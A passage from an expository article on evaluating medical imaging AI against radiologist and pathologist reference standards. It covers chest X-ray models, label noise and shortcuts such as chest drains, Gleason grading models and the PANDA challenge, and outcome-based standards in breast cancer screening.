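The model was significantly better than the radiologists at detecting atelectasis and significantly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, emphysema and hernia. The differences on the other 10 findings were not significant, but this does not show that the model and the radiologists were equally good. The pneumonia result, for example, is compatible with a lead of 0.125 for the model or 0.087 for the radiologists.

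Atelectasis is also an odd finding for the model to detect better than radiologists. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that it isn't always clinically important, particularly if the X-ray shows something else. Radiologists who don't usually report it may be out of practice at marking every case.

CheXNeXt did worse than radiologists on the three findings where CheXNet had scored highest against labels from reports: emphysema (0.937), an enlarged heart (0.925) and hernia (0.916). The models and their tests differ, but both learned from ChestX-ray14. In Oakden-Rayner's sample from that collection, most images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin rather than the lung disease. A model that learned to find air under the skin would score well against the report labels and badly against specialists looking for the lung disease. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest instead that emphysema is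 hard to recognise because it changes both lungs evenly. They propose collecting more labelled data, which would help little if the new labels had the same fault.

Vocabulary also affected the results. At the cut-offs the team had set in advance, CheXNeXt caught 75% of masses and the board-certified radiologists caught 50%. But the radiologists had often seen the lump and called it a nodule, the word for a smaller one. When the team merged the two findings, the gap narrowed, with a sensitivity of 72% for the model and 67% for the radiologists.

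### How CheXNeXt's team repaired its labels

Because many of the report labels were wrong, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNeXt in two stages. They first trained several networks on the original labels, averaged their predictions, and converted the averages to yes-or-no predictions using the cut-off that gave the best average F1 on separate tuning images. They then marked a finding as present if either the original label or the networks' prediction was positive. They trained new networks on these expanded labels and averaged the predictions of ten of them to make CheXNeXt.

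This procedure can restore findings that radiologists left out of their reports. In the earlier example, radiologists mentioned fluid around the lung in only 30% of the intensive-care patients who had it. An ideal network would score all of those patients at about 0.3. The procedure would then add every missing label if the cut-off were below 0.3 and none if it were above.

The relabelling procedure never removes a label, so an "emphysema" label that actually refers to air under the skin stays in the training data. Relabelling improved the model's performance on 11 findings and worsened it on 3.

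### CheXpert's readers against the model's curve

Irvin and colleagues had three radiologists read the 500 CheXpert test studies, which came from randomly chosen patients. A separate panel of five radiologists set the reference standard. The model's curve passed above all three readers' points for an enlarged heart, pulmonary edema and fluid around the lungs, above two of the three for consolidation, and below all three for atelectasis.

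Atelectasis is the only finding on which CheXNeXt beat its readers, and the only one on which CheXpert's model did worse than all of its readers. Both models are the same type of network and learned from labels taken from radiology reports. The two studies used different hospitals and different panels of radiologists, and radiologists disagree about atelectasis so much that another panel might have reversed either result.

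The model did not beat the majority vote of the three readers, even on the three findings where it beat each of them individually. Voting removes some of the readers' random errors, so those errors probably explain part of the model's lead over individual readers.

A curve that passes above a reader's point shows that some cut-off would beat that reader, but the developer might not have chosen that cut-off. Irvin and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the differences were statistically significant. Three of the five panel members had labelled the 200 studies the team used to choose how to treat uncertain mentions, so the team partly tuned the model to the opinions of people who later judged it, although this wasn't enough to help it on atelectasis.

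### An adjudicated standard and realistic frequency

Majkowska and colleagues used two collections, ChestX-ray14 and more than 750,000 X-rays from hospitals in India. Most of their training labels came from a program that read reports, and radiologists labelled about 37,000 more images by eye. For each test image, three radiologists discussed their disagreements anonymously online to set the reference standard. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019), consensus rose from 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after discussion.

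The researchers had added extra positive cases to the Indian test set, so they weighted the results to match how common such cases were in the hospitals. *Deep Learning System for Diagnosis of Chest Conditions from Chest Radiograph* (2022), a patent application covering the same four findings, describes the method. The developer sorts images into groups, for example by label, and weights each test image by the number of images from its group in the full collection divided by the number in the test set.

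Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays whose reports mention a pneumothorax and 10,000 whose reports don't. The test set contains all 100 from the first group and 400 from the second, so each of the 400 gets a weight of 25. The panel confirms the 100 reported cases and finds 4 unreported ones among the 400. The model detects 90 of the reported cases and 1 of the unreported ones. Its unweighted sensitivity is 91 out of 104, or 88%. Its weighted sensitivity is (90 + 25) out of (100 + 100), or 58%.

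The weighted figure is much lower because the model does badly on the cases that reports miss, and the unweighted test set has too few of them. The weighted figure is also unstable, since catching one more of the four would have raised the model's weighted sensitivity to 70%.

| Finding | AUC in India, weighted | AUC on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.91 | 0.94 |
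| Fracture | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Nodule or mass | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Four radiologists who weren't on the panels read the same images. Steiner and Shetty (2019) report in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* that the models matched the radiologists on all four findings in both collections.

The same four radiologists caught about 79% of pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% in the Indian set, which Steiner and Shetty take to contain harder cases. A model could therefore match the radiologists on the Indian set and still miss nearly half of the pneumothoraces there.

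The models and the radiologists also made different mistakes. In some images the model found an abnormality that all four readers had missed. In others at least two readers were right and the model was wrong, as when it mistook a granuloma, a small and usually harmless lump, for a nodule. Steiner and Shetty therefore think combining the two is the most promising approach.

### Chest drains as a shortcut

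A model can also score well on a finding without detecting the disease. Of the pneumothorax cases that Oakden-Rayner checked in ChestX-ray14, 80% had a chest drain. Drains are easy to see on an X-ray, so a network that learns to recognise them will predict the label well. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that occurs with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease itself.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, and report labels mark 100 of them as pneumothorax. Drains appear in 80 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. A program that only detects drains would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and an AUC of 0.875. CheXNet's AUC for pneumothorax, measured against report labels, was 0.889. A score of about this size is therefore possible without recognising a single pneumothorax, though this doesn't prove that CheXNet relied on drains. The drain detector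 would miss every patient who hasn't been treated yet, and those are the patients doctors need to be alerted to.

The shortcut works less well when the reference labels come from a panel that looks at the images. If the lung has fully re-expanded in half of the 80 patients with drains, the panel will label those 40 X-rays negative. The drain detector's sensitivity then falls to 67% and its specificity to 91%, giving an AUC of 0.79. CheXNeXt's AUC of 0.944 against the specialists' labels is well above that, so the model probably uses more than the drain.

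But that score combines patients with and without chest drains. In one of CheXNeXt's published examples, the model correctly identified a pneumothorax in a patient with two chest drains. The heat map, which shows the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer, highlighted a drain rather than the pneumothorax. In a similar example from CheXNet, the heat map highlighted the abnormal lung. One image from each model is weak evidence of how often either uses drains as a shortcut.

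A developer could measure this by scoring only the patients without drains. The drain detector's AUC would fall to 0.5, while a radiologist's would fall only to the extent that untreated cases are harder to see.

### How the reference standard changes the winner

A July 2026 study from Cambridge, *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measures how much the results depend on the choice of reference. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The consultants also labelled the 650 reports without seeing the X-rays.

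Of the 794 positive image labels across 12 findings, 469 (59%) were negative in the report. Of the 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the image. A finding that a report didn't mention apparently counted as negative. The direction of the mismatch depended on the finding. The reports lacked 75% of the atelectasis cases in the image labels, while the image labels lacked 63% of the consolidation cases in the reports.

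The consultants agreed closely about what the reports meant, with quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.94 on the four most common findings. They agreed much less about the images, from 0.67 for fluid around the lung down to 0.15 for atelectasis. They agreed most about consolidation when reading reports (0.94), but the report labels for it hardly matched the image labels (about 0.22). The senior radiologist attributed many such mismatches to the image readers not having the patient's history. A reader who knows that a patient has an infection can call a grey patch "consolidation", but may settle for "opacity" without that information.

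The Cambridge team then ranked 21 models, some of them in several versions, by AUC against each set of labels. The model that ranked first for atelectasis on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels, and the model that ranked first for consolidation on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. The order hardly changed for fluid around the lung, with a rank correlation of about 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

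The rankings were least stable among vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, after the team trained them further on Cambridge X-rays. For atelectasis, their rank correlation between the two references was only 0.21, although this group included several of the best models. Part of the reshuffling occurs because the models have similar scores, so a tiny change in AUC can move one several places.

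Even two sections of the same report can lead to different labels. The team also labelled 735 X-rays from the Boston collection and, separately, the findings and impression sections of the reports on those X-rays. Labels from the two sections had an average kappa of 0.31.

The models' average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels, although most of the models had learned from reports. A model can't reproduce what the radiologist knew from the patient's history, so training may remove some of that information and leave what is visible in the image. The Cambridge researchers are more sceptical of claims like CheXpert's, warning that a model that beats radiologists against image labels may only be following that labelling convention more closely.

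### Combining two radiologists' labels

Few developers can afford to have a senior radiologist settle every disagreement over labels, so the Cambridge team tested whether a formula could do it. Each formula combined the two consultants' image labels and did not use the X-ray itself. The table shows how closely each formula agreed with the senior radiologist's final labels, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa.

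| Rule for combining the labels | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Present only if both say so | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Present if either says so | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
| MACE | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

The senior radiologist evidently tended to side with whichever consultant had reported the finding, as panels did with fractures. Dawid-Skene probably did badly because two labelers who disagree provide little evidence about which of them is reliable. MACE, a related method that gives less weight to unreliable labelers, only matched the simplest rule. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two people, so the team marked those cases as uncertain. That gave kappas of 0.76 to 0.87, but the kappa for atelectasis fell to 0.14 when the uncertain labels counted as disagreements.

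The team also trained small networks on the senior radiologist's decisions, and these reached a kappa of 1.00 on atelectasis. The senior radiologist may have settled those disputes by a consistent habit, or the networks may have fitted these 650 cases too closely. Either way, agreement with the senior radiologist doesn't show that the networks diagnosed the patients correctly.

### The newest models

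The most recent evaluations don't show that models have surpassed radiologists. The Cambridge study ranks the models against each other but not against human readers. Without further training, several of the vision-language models it tested did worse than chance on atelectasis and consolidation.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tests ChestEye, a commercial tool, on patients seen in São Paulo from June to August 2024. The reference standard is thoracic radiologists' reports, so any disagreement with them counts as the tool's mistake, and the tool could at best equal the specialists.

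*Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration that marks suspicious areas in eight categories, such as heart, lungs and bones. Seventeen radiologists labelled its training images directly, producing more than six million labels. The system had an AUC of 0.976 on 20,000 cases, measured against the judgments of a panel of radiologists. Radiologists had an AUC of 0.865 without the system and 0.900 with it.

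The system's score of 0.976 can't be compared directly with the radiologists' 0.865, because the radiologists read a different set of only 238 cases. Anderson and colleagues claim only that the system is on par with radiologists. They also list 17 radiologists as labelers for both the training set and the 20,000 test cases. If these were the same people, any error they shared would appear in both sets of labels, and the test would not reveal it.

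### How strong the claim is

Hwang, Park and colleagues provide the best evidence for the claim. Their algorithm separates normal X-rays from those that show lung cancer, active tuberculosis, pneumonia or pneumothorax. It had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.814 to 0.932 for three groups of physicians, including thoracic radiologists. With the algorithm's help, the groups reached 0.904 to 0.958, still below the algorithm alone. Vocabulary should also matter less in this task, because a reader who is unsure whether to write "opacity" or "consolidation" can still call the X-ray abnormal.

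CheXpert's results on an enlarged heart, edema and fluid support the same conclusion, with randomly chosen patients and readers who had not helped set the reference standard. Majkowska's team also found abnormalities that the model caught and all four radiologists missed, so differences in strictness don't always explain its advantage.

The main argument against the claim is that the test conditions differed from hospital practice. In the CheXNet, CheXNeXt and CheXpert comparisons, radiologists worked without the patient's history, and Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that the history and earlier X-rays improve their accuracy. The panel also lacked the history, so nobody in the test could diagnose as a hospital radiologist would. A model that outperforms radiologists under these conditions is better at reading isolated images, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

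The winning margins also vary with the finding, the hospital and the panel, and some of them come from wording or from random slips that a second opinion would catch. The evidence supports saying that some models detect certain findings better than a typical radiologist who reads alone and sees only the image, but not that they read chest X-rays better than radiologists can. Most hospitals have one radiologist read each X-ray, though, so a model that catches that person's slips could be useful even if a panel would still beat it.

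## Judging Gleason grading models by specialist panels

A biopsy can sometimes settle a dispute about a chest X-ray, but no other test gives the right grade when pathologists disagree about how aggressive a prostate cancer looks in a biopsy. Developers of grading models therefore compare them with panels of specialists. A few have also checked whether the grades predict which patients' cancer comes back or kills them.

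### Patterns, scores and grade groups

Cancer distorts the small glands in prostate tissue. The Gleason system, which dates from 1966, sorts the distortion into five patterns. In pattern 3 the glands are small but separate. In pattern 4 they are poorly formed or fused, and in pattern 5 the cells grow in nests or cords. Pathologists now rarely report patterns 1 and 2 on biopsies.

A biopsy's Gleason score is its most common pattern plus the highest of the others, so a tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3+4. The 2014 revision sorts these scores into five grade groups.

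| Grade group | Gleason scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3+3 or lower |
| 2 | 3+4 |
| 3 | 4+3 |
| 4 | 4+4, 3+5, 5+3 |
| 5 | 4+5, 5+4, 5+5 |

Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, describe how the Gleason grade affects treatment at two points. After a biopsy, it helps doctors decide whether a man only has regular check-ups or has his prostate removed or irradiated. After surgery, it helps them decide whether he also gets radiotherapy or hormone therapy, which can hold back the cancer but can have serious side effects. A grade that is too high can lead to an unnecessary operation, and one that is too low can leave a dangerous cancer untreated.

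Pathologists often disagree about Gleason grades. Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring*, cite studies in which pathologists' scores differed in 30% to 53% of cases. Glands change gradually from one pattern to the next, but the pathologist has to choose one. A slide is also a flat slice through a three-dimensional gland, so the same gland can look different depending on the cut.

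The pathologist then estimates by eye how much of the tumour each pattern occupies. A tumour with 55% pattern 3 and 45% pattern 4 is in group 2, and one with the percentages reversed is in group 3, so a ten-point difference between two estimates can change the group.

Practice improves grading, and specialists in prostate pathology agree with each other more than general pathologists do. Seven of the 20 general pathologists who answered Nagpal's survey saw ten or fewer prostate cases a month.

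### Four tests of three labelling methods

Nagpal's team had pathologists mark regions on 912 slides of surgically removed prostates as non-tumour or as pattern 3, 4 or 5, which took about 900 hours. A network learned from 112 million small patches of these slides. A simpler program then learned to turn the amount of each pattern into a grade group, using 1,159 slides that pathologists had graded. The team later tested a model for biopsies in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Gleason Grading* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2020).

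In *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ström, Kartasalo and colleagues relied on one expert, Lars Egevad, to grade all 6,682 training biopsies from 976 Swedish men and mark the cancer on the glass slides with a pen.

Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning*, took their grades from the pathology reports of a Dutch hospital and used 4,712 biopsies for training. Trained non-experts outlined each biopsy on the slide and gave it the score from the report. Because a report doesn't show which glands have which pattern, software produced the detailed labels in four steps:

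1. One existing program outlined the tumour, and another removed everything that wasn't gland tissue.
2. A first network learned only from biopsies with a single pattern (3+3, 4+4 or 5+5), where every tumour gland should have the same label.
3. That network labelled the glands in all the biopsies, including the mixed ones.
4. The software deleted labels that clearly contradicted the report, and the final network learned from the rest.

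Each team compared its model with a panel and with other readers.

| Test | Reference standard | Model | Comparison readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagpal and colleagues, 331 slides of removed prostates | One specialist per slide, who had seen at least three general pathologists' reviews | 70% exact agreement | 29 general pathologists, average 61% |
| Nagpal and colleagues, 498 biopsies with tumour | Two specialists from a panel of six, and a third if they differed | 71.7% exact agreement | 19 general pathologists, 58.0% |
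| Ström and colleagues, 87 biopsies | 23 specialists, each compared with every other | Linear kappa 0.62 | The same specialists, 0.60 to 0.73 |
| Bulten and colleagues, 100 biopsies | Three specialists, who discussed the hardest cases | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.854 | 13 pathologists and two trainees, median 0.819 |

The two kappas in the table are on different scales, because linear weighting uses the distance between the grades and not its square.

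Nagpal's models beat general pathologists at grading in both tests. In the 2019 test, the ten pathologists who read every slide were 53% to 73% accurate, and the model was more accurate than eight of them. That test has a weaker standard, because each reference grade came from one specialist and the team excluded 20 slides that the specialist could not diagnose confidently.

In the biopsy test, the specialists could look at three slices of each biopsy and an extra slice stained to help identify cancer. The model did better than the general pathologists only at grading. In deciding whether a biopsy contained cancer at all, the model agreed with the specialists 94.3% of the time, and the general pathologists agreed with them 94.7% of the time. Neither test scored individual specialists on the same scale, so neither shows whether the model matched specialists.

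Bulten's team reported the clearest case of a model surpassing its labels. They labelled the test biopsies with the same report-based method used for the training data and compared those labels with the specialists' consensus. The labels matched the consensus grade group 72% of the time, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.853. The model's kappa on the full test set of 535 biopsies was 0.918.

Some of the label errors came from reports so brief or inconsistent that it was hard to tell which biopsy a score belonged to. These errors don't depend on how the tissue looks, so the trained model should not repeat most of them. They also aren't grading mistakes by the pathologists who wrote the reports, so the improvement from 0.853 to 0.918 doesn't show that the model graded better than those pathologists.

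How Bulten's model compares with other readers depends on the measure. By quadratically weighted kappa, it beat 10 of the 15 readers. By the share of biopsies assigned exactly the right grade group, it beat only three, although its gap from the median reader was not statistically significant. Most of its errors were off by one group, between 2 and 3 or between 4 and 5, which quadratic weighting penalizes only lightly.

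Suppose a pathologist grades 85 of 100 biopsies correctly and is two grade groups off on the other 15, while a model grades 70 correctly and is one grade group off on the other 30. The squared errors total 60 for the pathologist and 30 for the model, so the model would usually have the higher quadratically weighted kappa despite being wrong twice as often.

The model did significantly better than the readers with less than 15 years of experience, and about as well as those with more. Bulten's team also compared each reader with every other reader, leaving out the three specialists, and the model's median agreement was among the top three. One would expect this from a model that has averaged out individual errors, as CheXNet may have done on chest X-rays.

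### One expert's habits

Ström's team chose a single labeler to keep the network from learning from conflicting labels for the same pattern. To reduce errors further, they trained the part of the model that tells the patterns apart only on biopsies that contained a single pattern. Consistent labels make a grading rule easier to learn, but the model may learn a rule particular to that labeler.

Suppose 60% of specialists call a certain borderline arrangement of glands pattern 3, and 40% call it pattern 4. A model trained on the labels of one specialist who always calls it pattern 4 will do the same and agree with 40% of specialists, whereas a model trained on labels from many specialists will learn to call it pattern 3 and agree with 60%.

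Testing a model against labels from the expert who labelled its training data can't show that it has surpassed that expert. On 1,631 test biopsies, Ström's model had an AUC of 0.997 for detecting cancer, but the reference diagnoses came from Egevad's reports. Ström and colleagues acknowledge that the model could not be more sensitive than Egevad by that standard, even if it found cancer that he had overlooked. Such oversights happen, and the paper cites a study in which two pathologists examined the same 407 cases and one found cancer in 231, the other in 202.

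The informative test used 87 biopsies that 23 specialists from several continents had graded independently. The model's average kappa with the specialists was 0.62, near the bottom of their range. Egevad, who labeled the model's training data and was also on the panel, scored 0.73, the highest of the 23. A model that copied Egevad perfectly would also have scored 0.73, so this model's departures from Egevad's grading reduced its agreement with the panel, perhaps partly because the slides came from elsewhere.

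The model matched the less typical specialists but did not surpass the expert who labelled its training data. Training on one expert's grades worked because those grades were close to those of most specialists. If the team had hired the panel member who scored 0.60, a model that copied that person perfectly would also have scored 0.60, yet it would have done just as well when tested against that person's own reports.

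### The PANDA challenge

In 2020, the Dutch and Swedish groups combined their data for a public competition, the Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment challenge. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* that 1,010 teams took part. The teams trained their models on 10,616 biopsies, about half from each country. The Dutch grades came from routine pathology reports, and the Swedish ones from Egevad.

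Several teams saw wrong labels as a key problem, so they used software to find biopsies whose label was far from the model's prediction, and either dropped them from the training data or relabelled them. They repeated this as the model improved, removing more labels each time. This can catch a report matched to the wrong biopsy, but it wouldn't correct any consistent habit in Egevad's grading, because the model would learn the habit too. The leading teams also averaged the predictions of several networks, so their results don't show how much the cleaning helped.

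The organisers then ran 15 teams' algorithms themselves on biopsies that the teams had never had access to.

| Test set | Who set the reference standard | Average quadratic-weighted kappa | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two centres, 545 biopsies | Panels of three and four specialists | 0.931 | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| United States, 741 biopsies | Panel of six specialists | 0.862 | 98.6% | 75.2% |
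| Another Swedish hospital, 330 biopsies | Egevad alone | 0.868 | 97.7% | 84.3% |

(Sensitivity and specificity are for the algorithm whose results were typical of the 15.)

The algorithms found nearly all the cancers in biopsies from outside hospitals, but they also called many healthy biopsies cancer. In the American set, the typical algorithm made this mistake on about 63 of 254 healthy biopsies. The organisers suggest this happened because the slides differed from the training slides and because the teams had only European biopsies for setting their cut-offs. They doubt that different grading customs were the cause, because majority votes of European and American specialists agreed closely when each group graded the other's cases (kappas of 0.939 and 0.943).

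The outside Swedish set is a weaker test of the labels than the American one because Egevad, who graded it, had also supplied half of the training labels. The organisers note this exception and say that he agreed closely with other specialists elsewhere. The algorithms' kappas on the two outside sets were nearly equal, so they gained no obvious advantage from being judged by someone who had labelled their training data, although the hospitals also differed in other ways.

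How the algorithms compared with general pathologists depended on where the biopsies came from. On 70 Dutch biopsies, the algorithms' average kappa was 0.876, significantly higher than the 0.765 average for 13 pathologists from eight countries. On 237 American biopsies, the averages were about the same, at 0.828 for the algorithms and 0.820 for 20 American pathologists. The algorithms missed fewer cancers in the American biopsies (1.9% against 7.3%), but the typical algorithm's specificity was 75%, compared with 95% for the typical pathologist.

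The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* says that algorithms surpass pathologists who don't specialise in the prostate and are comparable to those who do. The American result is an exception to the first claim.

In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, 11 pathologists, some of them specialists, graded two sets of biopsies from outside hospitals. Their kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 on one set and from 0.64 to 0.76 on the other. The model scored 0.77 and 0.72, within the pathologists' range on each set. On the biopsies where the pathologists reached a consensus, the model's kappas rose to 0.903 and 0.855. Much of its apparent error was therefore on biopsies that the pathologists disagreed about.

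Kappas from different hospitals are hard to compare because they also depend on how widely the grades in a test set are spread. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, a review of studies from 2020 to 2025, lists an Indian system that correctly graded 89.4% of the test biopsies from its own hospital, with a kappa of 0.92. On Dutch biopsies, its accuracy was lower (85.3%) but its kappa was higher (0.96).

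### When the grading rules change

Pathologists revised the Gleason rules at conferences in 2005 and 2014, and each revision can make old labels out of date. A program can convert old scores to grade groups, such as 3+4 to group 2, but if the definition of a pattern changes, someone has to look at the tissue again.

Bulten's Dutch reports date from 2012 to 2017, so some predate the 2014 revision of the grading rules, which the specialists who set the reference standard followed. Where the old and new rules differ on a type of gland, the older labels are wrong in the same way each time. If most labels for that gland type follow the old rule, the model learns it, and only a panel that grades by the new rules would reveal the error.

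Newer guidelines also require more detail. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, a 2025 review, lists tumour length and the proportion of pattern 4 among the things pathologists must now report for every biopsy core. A model that labels individual glands, like Nagpal's or Bulten's, can calculate that proportion directly. Most of the leading PANDA teams trained their networks to predict only the grade group of the whole biopsy, so those networks would need new labels or a new design to calculate it.

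### Recurrence and death

Whether a patient's cancer returns doesn't depend on the grading rules, so researchers can use recurrence to test both a model and a panel. They measure how well the grades predict recurrence with the c-index, a version of AUC for patients followed for different lengths of time. It is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher grade has a recurrence first.

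Nagpal's team had follow-up data for 320 of the patients in the 2019 test. The specialists' grade groups had a c-index of 0.69, the model's 0.65 and the general pathologists' 0.63. This is the same order as in the comparison with the panel, which is some reason to trust specialists' grades as a standard. But the model's lead over general pathologists is only 0.02, and the team says that testing such differences would take larger groups of patients.

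Using the exact percentage of each Gleason pattern instead of a grade group raised the model's c-index to 0.697, about equal to the specialists' 0.690. Adding a category halfway between patterns 3 and 4 raised it to 0.704. If those small gains are real, the five grade groups discard some information that a model can measure but a pathologist can't easily estimate.

Wulczyn's team reported the strongest result. They trained a new network on the pathologists' markings from Nagpal's 2019 study and applied it to 2,807 men who had their prostates removed at an Austrian hospital between 1995 and 2014, with a median follow-up of 13 years. Among the 1,517 men whose original report contained a grade, the model's risk score had a c-index of 0.87 for death from prostate cancer, compared with 0.79 for the reports' grade groups, a difference of 0.08 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.15).

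The model also separated patients within the pathologists' groups. The pathologists had placed 436 men in groups 3 to 5. The model put 181 of them in its two lowest risk groups, and none of those 181 died of prostate cancer.

The network learned only from people's labels, so the result suggests that such a model can predict a patient's fate better than the grades in routine reports. There are several reasons for caution:

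- Only 53 of the 1,517 men died of prostate cancer, which is why the interval is so wide.
- The formula that turned the percentages of patterns 4 and 5 into a risk score was fitted to deaths in the same group of men, leaving out one man at a time. The pathologists' groups had no such adjustment, although Wulczyn and colleagues report similar results when they converted the percentages straight into grade groups.
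- The model measured every slide, typically about 30 per patient.
- The reports date from 2000 to 2014, so the pathologists followed the rules of their day, and part of the model's lead may come from the later rules.

The Austrian pathologists also hadn't labelled the training slides, so the study doesn't show that the model surpassed its own labellers. The study didn't include specialists, whose grades had predicted recurrence better than the model's in Nagpal's test.

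Other models have not clearly beaten the Gleason grade. *HistoEncoder* describes a model that groups prostate tissue into clusters by appearance and predicts death from prostate cancer using the share of tissue in each cluster. The model's c-index was 0.695, compared with 0.729 for the Gleason grade, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.153 to 0.086. Combining the clusters with the grade gave 0.728, no better than the grade alone.

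*Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* replaces the five Gleason groups with four risk groups developed using AI. The researchers evaluated the new groups on 2,647 men followed for at least ten years after surgery, and report that they predicted outcomes better than the Gleason groups. If other hospitals confirm this, training a model to copy even the best specialists' Gleason grades would limit how well it can predict outcomes.

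*Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol from December 2025, describes a test of an AI system on biopsies from ProMort, a Swedish-led group of patients. To avoid the problem of old grading rules, three specialists regrade the biopsies by the 2014 rules, without knowing the original diagnosis or whether a patient is a case or a control. The protocol has no results yet.

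## Testing against biopsy, follow-up and patient outcomes

Researchers could check Gleason grades against records of which men died, which don't depend on anyone's reading of the slides. A panel that reads the same image as the model can't provide that independent check, and it can hide large errors. In a constructed example, sign S always means disease, but labelers miss it 70% of the time, and the model trained on their labels misses it every time.

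### Scoring the model on sign S by majority vote

Suppose three new readers vote independently on each image that shows S, and each misses it 70% of the time, as the labelers do. All three miss it on 34.3% of these images and exactly two miss it on 44.1%, so the majority vote is "healthy" on 78.4% of them. The model always answers "healthy", so it agrees with the vote on 78.4% of them too.

A fourth reader, working alone, agrees with the vote when both say "healthy" (0.7 × 0.784 = 0.549) or both say "diseased" (0.3 × 0.216 = 0.065), which happens 61.4% of the time. On ordinary images, where readers make random errors on 20% of them, the model agrees with the vote 89.6% of the time and the reader 73.8%, by the same arithmetic.

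| Images | Model agrees with vote | Reader agrees with vote | Model actually right | Reader actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 73.8% | 100% | 80% |
| Showing sign S | 78.4% | 61.4% | 0% | 30% |

Scored against the vote, the model leads the reader by 16 points on ordinary images and by 17 points on S. These scores give no evidence that the model fails on S or that the reader does better there.

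Adding readers makes the problem worse. A panel of 15 votes "healthy" on 95% of the images with S, so the model would score 95% and the reader 68%. Discussion can help, but only if at least one panelist recognises S. If that person always persuaded the other two, a panel of three would call 66% of these images diseased, and the reader would score 44% and the model 34%. A biopsy of the patients with S would expose the labelling error even if no panelist recognised the sign.

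### Building an outcome-confirmed standard

With an outcome-confirmed standard, the correct answer for each scan comes from evidence outside the image. The evaluator first chooses the event that counts as disease, which in cancer screening is usually a cancer confirmed by biopsy. Pathologists sometimes misread biopsies, but their mistakes have little to do with what makes a tumour hard to see on a scan, so a model trained on readings of scans is unlikely to share them.

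The evaluator then decides how long to wait for the event, and this choice greatly affects the score. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. Britain invites women for screening every three years, so the team followed the women in the study for 39 months to allow for late appointments.

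| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the AI had flagged at the start |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening visit itself | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between visits (interval cancers) | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next visit, three years later | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The system's sensitivity is 91% or 54%, depending on which cancers are counted. The first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7% against the full list of cancers. Because the length of follow-up affects which cancers are counted, sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods can't be compared directly.

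A long follow-up window also includes tumours that nobody could have seen on the original scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%), even in hindsight. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a similar review of 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in layers. Radiologists judged that 8 had plainly been missed, 19 had left no trace and the rest showed minimal signs. As with any panel, though, a sign that the radiologists don't recognise is recorded as no sign. The AI system in the tomosynthesis study marked the right spot in 16 of the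 46 cases and a wrong spot in 11.

### Patients who never had a biopsy

Doctors don't biopsy people whose scans look normal. If an evaluation includes only cancers that a biopsy confirmed at the time, the readers' own decisions determine which cancers count, a problem called verification bias.

Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer. Readers recall 70 of them for further tests. The model flags 80, including 60 of the readers' 70 and 20 of the 30 they missed. If only the readers' recalls lead to biopsies, only those 70 cancers are confirmed. The readers then appear to have found 100% of the cancers and the model 86% (60 of 70), and the model's 20 extra finds count as false alarms. Once follow-up reveals the other 30 cancers, the readers' score falls to 70% and the model's to 80%.

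Comparing the AI with the human readers only on the screen-detected cancers in Kelly and colleagues' study would favour the readers, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if the screening programme recalled the woman. The programme's decisions about that group are therefore right almost by definition.

Testing a model only on cancers that people found at screening can distort the measurement of progress. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the old version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, the figure was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the old version.

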